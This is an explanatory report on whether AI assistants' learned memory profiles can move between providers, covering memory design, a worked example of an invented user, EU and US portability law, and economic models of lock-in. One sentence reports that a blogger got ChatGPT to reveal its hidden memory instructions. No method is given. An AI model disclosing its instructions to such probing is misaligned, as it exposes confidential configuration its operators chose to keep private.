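# Portable preference profiles: should what one AI assistant learns about you move to another?

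## What a learned preference profile is and how it can move

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat programs that run on large language models, neural networks that produce text in reply to text. Over months of use, an assistant builds a lasting record of its user, including her preferred answer length, diet, workplace and worries. That record, in whatever form the provider stores it, is a *learned preference profile* (profile for short). *Assistant memory* is the product feature that builds the profile and uses it in later conversations.

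Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude after two years starts again with a program that has no record of her diet, her projects or the tone she likes. Her own instructions and the documents she uploaded are easy cases for transfer. It is much less obvious what should happen to the old assistant's guesses about her, facts about her relatives, or data that no human can read.

The oldest profiles are under three years old. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small portion of users on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and launched it that April, according to *Dreaming*, a company account from June 2026. That version kept *saved memories*, short text entries about the user that the user can usually see. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI added *chat-history reference*, which lets the assistant draw on past conversations directly, without a visible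 list of entries. Google gave paying Gemini subscribers "Saved Info" on 19 November 2024, according to its *Release Notes*, and chat-history reference on 12 February 2025, according to its *Release updates*. Claude was the last of the three to get memory, which reached the Team plan on 11 September 2025, the Enterprise plan a week later, individual subscribers from 23 October, and free users on 2 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

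### How assistant memory works

Chatting with a model does not change it. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source memory system, starts from two limits. A model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed unless it is trained further, and the model can take in only so much text at once. Whatever an assistant carries from one conversation to the next therefore has to come from software around the model, which engineers call a harness. The harness saves information and later adds it to the model's input.

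Suppose a user asks for dinner ideas and mentions that she is vegetarian. A model reads the message and, if something in it looks useful for later, extracts an entry such as "The user is vegetarian." In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, the model that answered the user also extracted the entries. Willison (2024), who writes a technology blog, got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions for doing this. The model had a tool called `bio`, and any text it sent to the tool appeared in its input in future conversations. The user could ask for an entry, but did not have to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT data donated by 80 users, calls entries explicit when the user requested them and implicit when the system saved them unasked.

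OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on when to extract information about users. OpenAI replaced notes that the model wrote during the chat with "dreaming", a background process that reviews many conversations and rewrites the profile as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. Anthropic replaced a daily summary with separate entries that Claude writes during the conversation.

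Next the system stores the entry, usually with some information about it. The research prototype in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) gives each memory a time stamp, a few topic tags and links to the five most closely related memories, which it updates whenever it saves a new one. The prototype also keeps a separate user profile, which begins as a form with empty categories. A model fills in the user's name, age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone as the conversations go on.

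When the user asks the following week what to cook for friends, the system has to retrieve the entry. A short profile can go into the input whole, but years of conversation are too long for that, so the software searches them, typically with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. MemMachine splits each stored message into sentences, computes an embedding for each, and looks for the sentences closest to the new question. It then fetches the message before each match and the two after it, ranks these clusters, and passes on the best. The neighbouring messages matter because people often refer to things loosely in conversation. For example, a search for "the restaurant recommendation" may find the message with the recommendation but miss the one in which the user ruled out anything expensive.

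Finally, the harness places what it found in the model's input, next to the new question. The model processes "The user is vegetarian" like any other text, and its answer includes lentils. Because the profile is ordinary input text, any assistant can easily reuse it, but its influence on an answer is hard to trace. ChatGPT can list the personal sources it used below an answer, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

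Mistakes can enter at each step, and extraction looks like the worst place for them. Wang and colleagues argue that systems which have a model extract facts from every message accumulate errors over time, so they keep the raw conversations. They work for the company that makes MemMachine and are criticising its competitors, so their comparison deserves some caution. But they seem right that nobody can check an extracted entry without the conversation behind it. A checker needs the entry's *provenance*, a record of where it came from, when, and who changed it.

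### Four forms of profile

The pipeline leaves different things on the provider's computers, depending on the design.

| Form | What the provider stores | Can a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text entries | Short sentences or topic files about the user | Yes, if the provider shows them |
| Searchable past chats | Whole conversations, with an index for searching them | Yes, but not what the assistant will make of them |
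| Numerical vectors | Lists of numbers computed from the user's texts or ratings | No |
| Adjusted model weights | Changes to the model's own numbers, trained on one user's data | No |

Users cannot always see the readable text described in the first row. ChatGPT shows a memory summary that the user can correct, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's current, plainer design, in which short files organized by topic hold everything Claude remembers. The user can read, edit or delete each file.

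MemMachine uses embeddings only to index sentences that it also stores as text, so a new provider can discard the embeddings and compute its own. But a system can also train a vector directly on a user's ratings, so that the numbers themselves represent her taste. There is then no text from which to compute a new vector, and the old one works only with the model it was trained with.

Adjusted weights have the same problem, but worse. Wang and colleagues discuss MemOS, a research system that combines text with two deeper kinds of memory: saved intermediate states of the model's computation, and knowledge trained into the weights. Both need access to the model's internals, which closed commercial services do not give to outsiders, and another company's model could not use them as they are. Memory systems that use only text can work with any provider. So the forms of profile a person can read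 are, broadly, also the forms another assistant can use. This helps anyone who wants to move profiles between assistants, though it results from how the models work and nobody planned it.

### What the user said, did and never said

Profile data also differs by origin. *Stated* data is what the user said or handed over, *observed* data is what the system logged of her behaviour, and *inferred* data is what the system concluded from either. Claude's monthly recap, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 and which works only with memory switched on, includes the user's most active day and peak hour, which are observed data. It also includes remarks on how she works with Claude, which are at least partly inferred because they go beyond the log.

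This distinction differs from the one between explicit and implicit memories. A user who mentions that she is vegetarian while discussing a recipe has stated it, even if she never asked ChatGPT to save it. OpenAI also classifies preferences by what they are for. Some are instructions for how the assistant should respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), some are personal constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and some are implicit ("I live near San Francisco" implies that restaurant tips should be local). Few people would object to an inference as small as the San Francisco one. Other inferences go much further beyond what the user said, and a profile may store them in the same kind of sentence.

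A preference favours one option over another in some kind of situation, such as short answers over long ones, while a value is a view about what matters, from which many preferences follow. "Family before career", for example, bears on job offers, house moves, working hours and money. If an assistant wrongly applies "short answers", the user notices at once and asks for more detail, but if it wrongly applies "family before career", its advice on a job offer may be biased without any visible sign. Few people tell a chat program their values, so profile entries about values will probably rest on inference more often than entries about formatting or food.

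### An example with eight entries

An invented user, Marta, illustrates these differences. She is 41, works in the back office of a bank and is thinking about retraining as a teacher. She has used the same assistant for two years, and it has stored eight pieces of information about her.

| Entry | How the assistant came by it | Origin | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Use bullet points, at most 150 words" | Marta typed it as a standing instruction | Stated | Text entry |
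| Her CV | She uploaded it to get help with a cover letter | Stated | File |
| Log of late-night use | The system recorded many chats after midnight | Observed | Usage log |
| "Vegetarian" | She mentioned it when she asked for recipes | Stated | Text entry |
| "Afraid of failing at a career change" | The system concluded it from her chats about retraining | Inferred | Text entry |
| "Prefers financial caution" | The system concluded it from her questions about savings accounts | Inferred | Text entry |
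| "Sister has diabetes" | Marta mentioned it when she planned a family dinner | Stated, about someone else | Text entry |
| A vector trained on her ratings | The system computed it from her thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Inferred | Vector |

The CV and the log belong in the profile because an assistant can draw on such material, even though they are not strictly memory entries. ChatGPT's memory, for instance, can use uploaded files and the user's Gmail account if she has connected it.

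The entry about Marta's fear of failure is based on a real one. Dash and colleagues quote a ChatGPT memory entry saying that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions." The user may have told ChatGPT this directly, or the system may have inferred it from hints. The sentence reads the same either way. Marta's entry is an inference, but without a record of its provenance, neither she nor a new assistant could tell.

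The entry "Prefers financial caution" could describe either a preference or a value. Marta asked about fixed-rate savings accounts three times in one spring because she was saving for her course fees. Her questions are evidence of a preference about this money for this year, but the entry describes a general trait. A new assistant that reads it might steer her away from risk in her pension or career too.

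The entry about her sister's diabetes concerns a person who never used the assistant and has no say. Whether the entry would exist depends on the provider. Claude leaves health out of memory by default, though the wording in the August 2026 announcement, "your health", makes it unclear whether a sister's illness counts. Nobody can interpret the vector, and Marta could correct it only by rating more answers.

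### Three ways to move a profile

Marta can move the profile herself, as a file or a pasted summary. Gemini's import tool, which Google released on 26 March 2026, accepts both. For the summary, she pastes a prompt from Google into her old assistant and copies the reply into Gemini. The old assistant writes the summary anew, so it may leave out parts of the stored profile, and it cannot include the vector. But Marta can read the summary and delete the line about her fear of failing before Gemini receives it.

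The file is a ZIP archive of Marta's raw conversations, from which a new assistant can extract its own entries. If she deleted "afraid of failing at a career change" from her old profile but kept the chats about retraining, the new assistant may well draw the same conclusion. It can also recreate the late-night log, because the ChatGPT exports that Dash and colleagues analysed include the time each message was created, which is enough to work out when someone is awake.

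In a *direct transfer*, the old provider sends the data straight to the new one at the user's request, without the user handling a file. Android Authority reported at the release of Gemini's tool that it has no direct connection to other assistants, so users must export their data by hand. A direct transfer could carry more than a summary does, including time stamps and provenance, if the two companies agree on a format. Marta might not realise how much is being sent unless one of the companies shows her the contents first.

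Agreeing on a format is easier for some parts of the profile than for others. The Data Transfer Initiative works with service providers on tools for moving personal data. Its September 2026 essay, *The shifting locus of AI portability*, treats chat histories as manageable because their location is known and a clean schema can be written for them. The data that customises an assistant which acts on the user's behalf is richer, and the essay says its location is unclear. It may be in the software around the model or in a separate layer of personal "context".

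The remaining possibility is to use such a separate layer as a *shared context store*. The profile is kept outside any one assistant, and several assistants query it with the user's permission. MemMachine can technically do this, since different agents can connect to one memory server through standard interfaces and the server does not depend on a particular company's model. Marta then connects her new assistant to the store without moving her profile at all.

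After a switch by file or direct transfer, there are two copies of the profile, and they start to diverge from the first day. If Marta corrects "prefers financial caution" in Claude, ChatGPT still has the old entry. With a shared store, she corrects it once, and every assistant that queries the store gets the new version. But a false entry spreads just as easily, and whoever runs the store may hold everything about her in one place. A shared store also works only if the assistants rely on it. If one reads from the store but keeps building its own profile, Marta has another copy to maintain.

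## Legal texts: what the right to data portability covers

How much of her profile Marta can take with her depends partly on what the law requires her old provider to hand over. *Data portability* is a person's ability to obtain her data in a reusable form and have it moved to another service. The European Union grants this right in its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in its competition rules for the largest platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The GDPR applies to any assistant offered to people in the EU, but its portability right probably excludes much of what an assistant infers about its user. The DMA gives stronger rights, but only against services that the European Commission has designated, and the Commission has not designated any AI assistant.

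Both laws predate assistant memory, so lawyers have to apply terms drafted for playlists, search histories and smart meters to sentences a language model wrote about a person.

### Article 20 of the GDPR, condition by condition

Subject to several conditions, Article 20 gives a person the right to receive the personal data she has "provided to a controller" and to pass it on to another controller. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT.

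The first concerns the *legal basis*. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and Article 20 applies only if the ground is the person's consent or a contract with them. Another ground is "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent as long as the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. So a provider must let Marta take her data with her if it treats memory as part of the service she signed up for, but it can refuse if it treats memory as its own legitimate interest. The privacy policy states which ground the provider uses, but Marta is unlikely to notice it.

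The processing must also be *automated*. This excludes paper files, and every assistant meets it.

Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the word *provided*. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, issued guidelines that interpreted it broadly. *What if you move on from your AI companion?*, a legal analysis from early 2024, explains that the guidelines include data a company observes while a person uses its service, such as activity logs, search histories and raw smart meter readings. Under this interpretation, Marta can take the log of her late-night use, even though she didn't type it herself. The Working Party excluded inferred data, such as the results when a company uses an algorithm to categorise or profile its customers. The guidelines name personalisation as one of the processes that produce such data.

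The guidelines do not bind courts, which have had few chances to test them. According to a 2022 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited in the 2024 analysis, people seldom use the right and rarely go to court over it.

The data must arrive in a *structured, commonly used and machine-readable format*. In *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, Bendinelli (2025) found that most chatbots offer an export, usually a structured text file with the user's prompts, the responses and the time stamps. But the GDPR only encourages companies to make their formats work with one another and does not oblige the new provider to accept the file. In December 2025, Bendinelli knew of no chatbot that could import such data. The import tools of March 2026 changed that, though Article 20 did not require them.

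A person can ask for a direct transfer from one provider to another, but only where it is technically feasible. Critics cited in the 2024 analysis object that this condition rewards inaction, because a provider can avoid direct transfers by not building the connection they require. The European Commission's 2020 assessment of the GDPR found that the right had not reached its potential and that its use was limited to a few sectors, such as banking and telecommunications, partly because standards were missing.

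Finally, the transfer must not harm the *rights of others*. The Working Party accepted that people can move some data about others, such as an address book, as long as the new provider handles the contacts for the user's purposes and not for its own. By the same logic, Marta could transfer "Sister has diabetes" if the new assistant uses it to help her plan dinners, but the new provider could not use it to build a profile of the sister. The rights of others also include trade secrets. A provider may argue that a vector trained on Marta's ratings would reveal something about its system, though this alone would not justify refusing her whole request.

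### Who provided a sentence that a model wrote?

Marta's message saying that she is vegetarian clearly falls under Article 20. It is less clear whether the entry the assistant saved from it does.

A provider that wants to withhold the entry can point out that memory is a personalisation feature, and that the Working Party excluded what a company creates through personalisation. It can also cite equally broad wording in the draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, published with the Commission in October 2025. The draft excludes from portability under the DMA whatever a gatekeeper itself produces from the user's data or activity. Read literally, this exclusion covers every memory entry a model writes, including a faithful copy of what the user said.

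The reply is that the GDPR defines personal data as information, and Marta supplied the information that she is vegetarian. The model selected and rephrased it. Speech recognition does something similar when it turns her voice into text, and Bendinelli notes that chatbots usually store only that text. It would be strange if a spoken instruction stopped being hers once the system transcribed it.

For "vegetarian" the reply seems right, since otherwise any company could escape Article 20 by rewording its users' data before storing it.

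The reply gets weaker the further an entry moves from the user's words. "Prefers financial caution" contains information that Marta never gave. "Afraid of failing at a career change" would be information she gave if she had written "I'm scared I'll fail", but the system inferred it. To apply the legal test, a provider would need a record, for each entry, of whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. Background processes like OpenAI's "dreaming" make this harder because they can mix what the user said with what the system concluded, even in a single sentence.

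Marta's own actions may change the answer. If she rewrites the entry about financial caution as "saving for course fees until 2027", the new words are hers. The same may hold if she tells the assistant to remember something. The draft guidelines include data created "at the request of the end user", such as saved playlists, in the DMA's portability right, and an entry Marta requested closely resembles a saved playlist. Dash and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit memories would then matter legally, at least under the DMA.

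This dispute matters less than one might expect, because Marta can take her messages either way and a new assistant can draw its own conclusions from them. However, she may lose the work she put into correcting the old profile. She can also ask to see inferred entries under the GDPR's separate right of access, but that right does not require the provider to send them to a competitor.

### The Digital Markets Act

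The DMA imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, companies that the Commission designates because their platforms are important gateways between businesses and users. Article 6(9) requires them to provide effective portability, free of charge, for data that users provide or generate through their activity on the service. Users can also authorise another company to fetch the data for them. Unlike Article 20 of the GDPR, Article 6(9) applies whatever legal basis the gatekeeper relies on to process the data. It also requires continuous, real-time access, whereas a company normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR.

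If Marta's old assistant were a designated service, she could authorise her new one to collect the data through a software interface. According to the draft guidelines, she should be able to choose the kind of data and the period, including future periods, and let the transfer run for as long as she has an account. The gatekeeper could remind her of the transfer at most once every three months. Whatever she told the old assistant would reach the new one soon afterwards. Bendinelli sees this as the main attraction, since people could keep several assistants equally well informed and judge them by their quality instead of by how much they have stored.

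The draft also addresses the case of Marta's sister more directly than Article 20 does. Article 6(9) covers other people's personal data if the user provided it or her activity generated it. The gatekeeper should offer tools for leaving such data out and should warn the user that she is responsible for what she moves. The right also covers data that exists only on the user's device, even if the gatekeeper never uses it.

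Lawyers disagree about inferred data. *What if you move on from your AI companion?* reads Article 6(9) as including it, because the text contains no explicit restriction. The draft guidelines exclude it. They deserve more weight because they come from the authorities that enforce the two laws, but they are not final. In March 2026, after a public consultation, the European Commission (2026) was considering whether to change them and expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year. It had not announced one by early December.

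All this matters little to Marta as long as no assistant is a designated service. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, counted seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services in April, including Google Search, Android, YouTube and WhatsApp. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a gatekeeper, but the duties apply only to designated services, and the Gemini app is not one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers.

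Many respondents to the consultation wanted the DMA to apply fully to AI. The Commission concluded that the law "does not need to be revised" and added no category for generative AI. It promised to assess whether some AI services should count as *virtual assistants*, a category that has been in the DMA from the start but has never had a designated service. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. Siri and Alexa easily fit this definition. A chatbot that only answers questions fits less well, but one that searches the user's Gmail or books a table seems to provide access to other services. The argument for designating assistants gets stronger as they do more of these tasks.

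Size is unlikely to prevent designation. The DMA's thresholds are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and Bendinelli thought that ChatGPT, with 800 million weekly users and a million business users overall, probably exceeded them. He was less sure which service the Commission would designate, since the chat service, the underlying model, the developer interface and the browser agent could each count separately. The Commission has not announced designating any assistant under the DMA since the review. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but under the Digital Services Act, which has no portability right.

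The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, treats AI that forms an integral part of a designated service as already covered by the DMA. Marta's questions to an AI feature inside Google Search might therefore be portable in real time, even though the same questions typed into the Gemini app are not.

Where Article 6(9) does apply, the review found more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, that had built the new portability tools into their products. People can now transfer their Google searches, Amazon purchases or TikTok likes. Bendinelli calls compliance "far from perfect", but these cases show that continuous transfer works at large scale for data with a simple structure. A profile made of free text and guesses would be harder to transfer.

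In July 2026 the Commission also issued an order under the DMA on how Google must let rival AI services work with Android, having opened proceedings in January. The order is based on the DMA's rules on interoperability, which cover operating system functions, rather than its rules on portability. It gives a rival assistant access to features of Marta's phone that Gemini can use, but not to anything Gemini has stored about her, so the rival still starts without a profile.

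### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people access to data from connected products such as cars, watches and heating systems. It explicitly covers virtual assistants, but only for data that relates to the use of such a product. If Marta asks an assistant to turn down the heating, the resulting data may fall under the Act, while her conversations about retraining do not. The Act also bars gatekeepers from receiving data under this right, so she could not use it to send her heating data to Google. The 2024 analysis criticises this as a limit on the user's choice.

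Another part of the Act, which could matter more, obliges providers of "data processing services", mainly cloud companies, to let customers switch to a competitor and take their data with them. This data includes the customer's inputs, the service's outputs, metadata from her use of the service, and data that she and the service generated together, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. A memory entry would fit that description much better than it fits "provided by" in Article 20.

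Whether a chatbot is a data processing service is unsettled. The definition requires on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, and it can include software that runs on the provider's computers. A chatbot is such software, and Marta has a contract for it. But she is buying answers and has no computing resources to configure, and the switching rules seem written for companies moving databases. The argument that a chatbot qualifies looks stronger for a business that runs its own assistant on a provider's platform than for a private user of a chat app.

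### The cookie argument and the Digital Omnibus

Some assistants keep their memory on the user's phone or computer instead of the provider's servers. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that EU law should treat this local memory like cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise visitors. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Article 5(3) covers local memory because it is information that the assistant stores on the user's device and must read again to use.

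People will disagree about the exception. A user who switches memory on has arguably requested it, in which case no further consent is necessary. This is harder to argue for the smartphones Zhang and Zhu describe, whose built-in assistants memorise instructions by default.

Zhang and Zhu also see a drawback to their reading. If Article 5(3) requires consent for local memory but not for memory on a company's servers, providers have a reason to choose the servers, even though local storage may protect privacy better. The rule should be only a small obstacle to portability, because the draft DMA guidelines treat reading data from a device to transfer it at the user's request as strictly necessary.

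Zhang and Zhu hoped that a pending reform, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), would resolve the problem. It would simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the Data Act. The proposal would have moved part of the cookie rules into a new Article 88a of the GDPR, to which legislators could have added a note on AI memory. In June 2026, a compromise text of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, deleted Article 88a and amended the ePrivacy Directive instead. The Council's final negotiating position followed on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position waives consent where storage is necessary to provide a service, measure audiences or keep the device secure. Local memory could fit the exemption for services, though the same doubt applies to memory that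 is on by default.

Other parts of the Omnibus could affect profiles more. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, and the Council refused. The refusal helps users whose profiles contain vectors, because a narrower definition would have made it easier for providers to argue that a list of numbers is not personal data.

The Council did accept the Commission's idea of writing AI into the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article under which companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system. Most of the debate has been about training models, but the new article could also affect portability, because Article 20 applies only to processing based on consent or a contract. A provider that moved its memory feature to legitimate interest could therefore take the profile out of the portability right. Nothing suggests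 that the Council intended this. Companies can already try it, but the new article would make it safer for them.

The Commission's proposal would also affect the right of access. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that companies could refuse, delay or charge for a request on the ground that its purpose is not exclusively data protection. Marta could face this if she asked for her inferred entries to take them to a competitor. But the change may not become law. In June 2026, a draft report from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

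### California and Utah

The United States has no general federal right to data portability, but several states have their own. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can ask a business for the specific pieces of personal information it has collected about them. Where technically feasible, the business has to deliver information "obtained from the consumer" in a structured, machine-readable format that they can send to another company.

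California treats inferences differently from the EU. The Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes, which comes close to defining a learned preference profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even if they generated them internally. So if Marta lived in California, she could demand to see "Prefers financial caution". It is less certain that she could demand it in a portable format, because an inference is not obviously something the business obtained from her.

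Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in July 2026, sets stronger technical requirements than California's law. It requires companies to let users move their data, including their network of contacts, and to connect with competing services. But it applies to social media, defined as services where account holders post content and connect with each other. An assistant whose content comes from a model does not fit that definition. The Act matters mainly as a precedent, because it shows that a state legislature is willing to require working connections between competitors and not just a file to download.

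### Marta's eight entries under each law

The table assumes that Marta's provider relies on consent or a contract. The DMA column shows what would follow if the Commission designated her assistant and adopted the draft guidelines unchanged. The last column assumes she is a California resident.

| Entry | GDPR Article 20 | DMA Article 6(9), if it applied | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Use bullet points, at most 150 words" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
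| Her CV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of late-night use | Yes, as observed data | Yes, as observed data | Probably |
| "Vegetarian" | Disputed, because a model wrote the entry | Disputed, but stronger if she asked the assistant to save it | Probably |
| "Afraid of failing at a career change" | No, according to the 2017 guidelines | No | She can see it; portable format doubtful |
| "Prefers financial caution" | No, according to the 2017 guidelines | No | She can see it; portable format doubtful |
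| "Sister has diabetes" | Disputed, because a model wrote it and it concerns someone else | Disputed only because a model wrote it | Disputed, because of the sister's rights |
| Vector trained on her ratings | No, but her clicks are portable | No, but her clicks are portable | Disputed |

The table has no column for the Data Act because the Act's rules on connected products cover none of the eight entries. If its switching rules applied to chatbots, they could cover most of the entries, perhaps even the two inferences in text form, but the provider would probably claim the vector as a trade secret.

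Marta's right to take her data is clearest for the entries she could most easily replace. She still has her CV, and she can retype her formatting instruction in a few seconds. A provider can most confidently withhold the inferences, which took the assistant two years of conversations to form. Marta may be glad to leave "Prefers financial caution" behind, since it is misleading. But the exclusion does not depend on whether an inference is accurate or whether she wants it, and the provider may still choose to export inferences.

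The law gives her the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used to train the vector, because she provided them, but not the vector itself. A new provider could train its own vector on those clicks if it also received the answers she was rating. A model wrote those answers, so a strict reading of "provided" would exclude them from Article 20, although chatbot exports usually include them. The answers would fit better under the draft DMA guidelines, since they are data created at the user's request.

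Moving the data does not remove it from the old service under any of these laws. Marta's former provider keeps all eight entries until she deletes them or its own retention period ends.

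## Economic models: lock-in and the effects of portability

The EU created its portability rights partly to help people change providers. A *switching cost* is what a user loses in time, money or quality of service by changing providers. *Lock-in* occurs when a user stays because this cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better rival. Portability lowers the switching cost, but users may not end up better off, because both they and companies may behave differently once data can move. In several economic models, some users lose.

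### What Marta loses when she switches

Even if a rival assistant runs on a model as good as the one Marta uses now, its answers will suit her less well until she has taught it her preferences again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that leaving an assistant may also be psychologically hard for a user who has confided in it.

Social networks are hard to leave for a different reason. If Marta leaves Facebook, she can take her photos, but her friends stay behind. Nobody else has to move when she changes assistants, so a good enough copy of her profile would remove most of the difficulty of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. AI agents can do the work of migration, which leaves two durable sources of lock-in: context that the user cannot export, and other people's refusal to move.

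In an invented example, the rival is worth $4 a month more to Marta than her present assistant, leaving the profile aside. Her old profile is worth $10 a month and would take six months to rebuild at a steady rate. Her shortfall therefore starts at $10 a month and falls to zero, averaging $5, so losing the profile costs her 6 × $5 = $30.

| How far ahead Marta looks | Gain from the better rival | Loss with no transfer | Loss if 60% carries over |
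| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | $24 | $30, so she stays | $12, so she moves |
| 12 months | $48 | $30, so she moves | $12, so she moves |

The $12 figure depends on the missing 40% still taking six months to rebuild. Even a poor transfer can matter, since transferring more than 20% of the profile is enough to change her six-month decision. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a profile carries over.

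If the rival is no better, Marta gains nothing from switching to offset the loss, so she stays however far ahead she looks. Her provider can exploit this by raising its price. If she looks a year ahead, it can charge up to $2.50 more a month before she would be better off leaving. If 60% of her profile carried over, it could charge only up to $1 more a month.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

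Companies can foresee all this before Marta has a profile. Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), the standard starting point, models companies that compete over two periods and whose customers face a cost if they switch in the second. Each company can then charge its existing customers more. Because the companies expect this, they compete hard for customers in the first period.

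Jeon, Menicucci and Nasr (2022) modelled the effects of portability in such a market in *Compatibility Choices, Switching Costs and Data Portability*. In their model, two equally strong companies each sell a pair of products that people use together, and each can offer discounts to the other's customers. If a locked-in customer will bring in an extra $30 later, each company cuts its first-period price by $30 to win her, so the early discount offsets the later overcharge.

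This works only if the price can fall far enough. If the normal price is $20 and the full discount is $30, the company would have to charge minus $10. Paying people to sign up would attract some who took the money and never used the service, so the price stops at zero and the company keeps the remaining $10. Jeon and colleagues found that in this case portability helps customers and reduces profits, because it limits the later overcharge that the early discount did not fully offset.

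When prices can fall freely, the model gives the opposite result. Portability makes it easier to win customers back in the second period, so losing them in the first matters less, and companies offer less to attract them. Both results assume that companies' decisions about compatibility are fixed. Portability can also lead companies to make their products compatible, which benefits customers in the model when prices can fall freely.

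### When portability helps the incumbent

In *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, Lam and Liu (2019) modeled a market with free services. An incumbent is alone in the first period, and an entrant with a better basic service may arrive in the second. Users decide how much data to give the incumbent, knowing they may switch later. Based on Article 20 of the GDPR, Lam and Liu assumed that users who switch can take the data they provided, but not what the incumbent inferred from it.

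The entrant wins users only if its basic service is better by more than

(1 − λ + b) × q.

Here q is the amount of data a user gave the incumbent, λ is the portable share of it (from 0 to 1), and b is the value of the incumbent's inferences per unit of data. Lam and Liu set the value of using the data itself at 1 per unit in each period. If the incumbent makes no inferences, b is zero and full portability (λ = 1) removes the barrier.

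Now let b be 3. If q stays the same, full portability lowers the barrier from 4q to 3q. But q may rise, because users get more out of data they can take with them. A user who is almost certain to switch gets one period's use from her data if she has to leave it behind, and two if she can take it along. In the model she then provides twice as much, so the barrier rises from 4 to 6 times the original q and portability makes the incumbent harder to beat. For the barrier to rise at every step from no portability to full portability, b has to be above 2, so the inferences must be worth a good deal more than the data.

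The evidence for this effect is thin. Lam and Liu point to a US scheme for household energy data, in which people seemed more willing to provide data that they could move. They also suggest that the model helps explain why Google stayed popular after it introduced its export tool, Takeout, in 2011, but there are many other possible explanations.

### How much data companies collect and sell

Users may also provide data in exchange for a service. *Data Portability on the Internet* (Wohlfarth, 2019) models services that decide how much data each user must hand over. Without portability, the incumbent demands extra data early on, because having to re-enter it discourages people from leaving. With portability, the incumbent demands less and the entrant demands more, since people who switch bring part of their data with them. The entrant earns more, and total surplus (the gains of users and companies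 together) rises unless portability is too expensive to implement. Some users are still worse off because the entrant demands more data.

Krämer and Stüdlein let users choose how much to reveal, in a 2019 article that Stüdlein (2022) reprints in *Data as a Common Good*. Their companies charge a price and also sell some of the data to third parties. Without portability, the incumbent sells less of it at first, so that users reveal more and find it harder to leave. Portability removes this reason for restraint. The incumbent then sells more data and charges less, while the entrant charges more, which hurts its new customers. Users respond to the greater disclosure by revealing less. (The article's introduction states the opposite, but the proof has them revealing less.)

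Krämer and Stüdlein assume that users don't anticipate a competitor's arrival, whereas Lam and Liu assume that users plan for it. This difference is a large part of why the two models give different results on whether people reveal more or less.

### Which assumptions fit AI assistants

| Assumption | Where it matters | Fit with AI assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The price cannot fall below zero | Jeon and colleagues, in one of their two cases | Good for free plans; paid plans have room for discounts |
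| People use one service at a time | Lam and Liu | Poor, since Marta can put the same question to two assistants |
| Inferences stay with the incumbent | Lam and Liu | Partial, since a new assistant can draw its own from exported chats |
| People provide more data if they can take it along | Lam and Liu | Doubtful, since most people write to an assistant to get an answer |
| The service decides how much data to collect | Wohlfarth | Poor for conversations, better for connected email accounts |
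| The provider sells user data | Krämer and Stüdlein | Depends on the provider |
| The entrant has less data than the incumbent | Lam and Liu | Good for a start-up, poor for Google |

Lam and Liu's warning seems weak for profiles in text form, because a new assistant can draw many of the same inferences from exported chats. The warning is stronger for Marta's vector and for what a provider learns from millions of users together. Lam and Liu found that portability is more likely to protect the incumbent when the incumbent's inferences draw on everyone's data, because each user ignores the benefit her own data brings to others.

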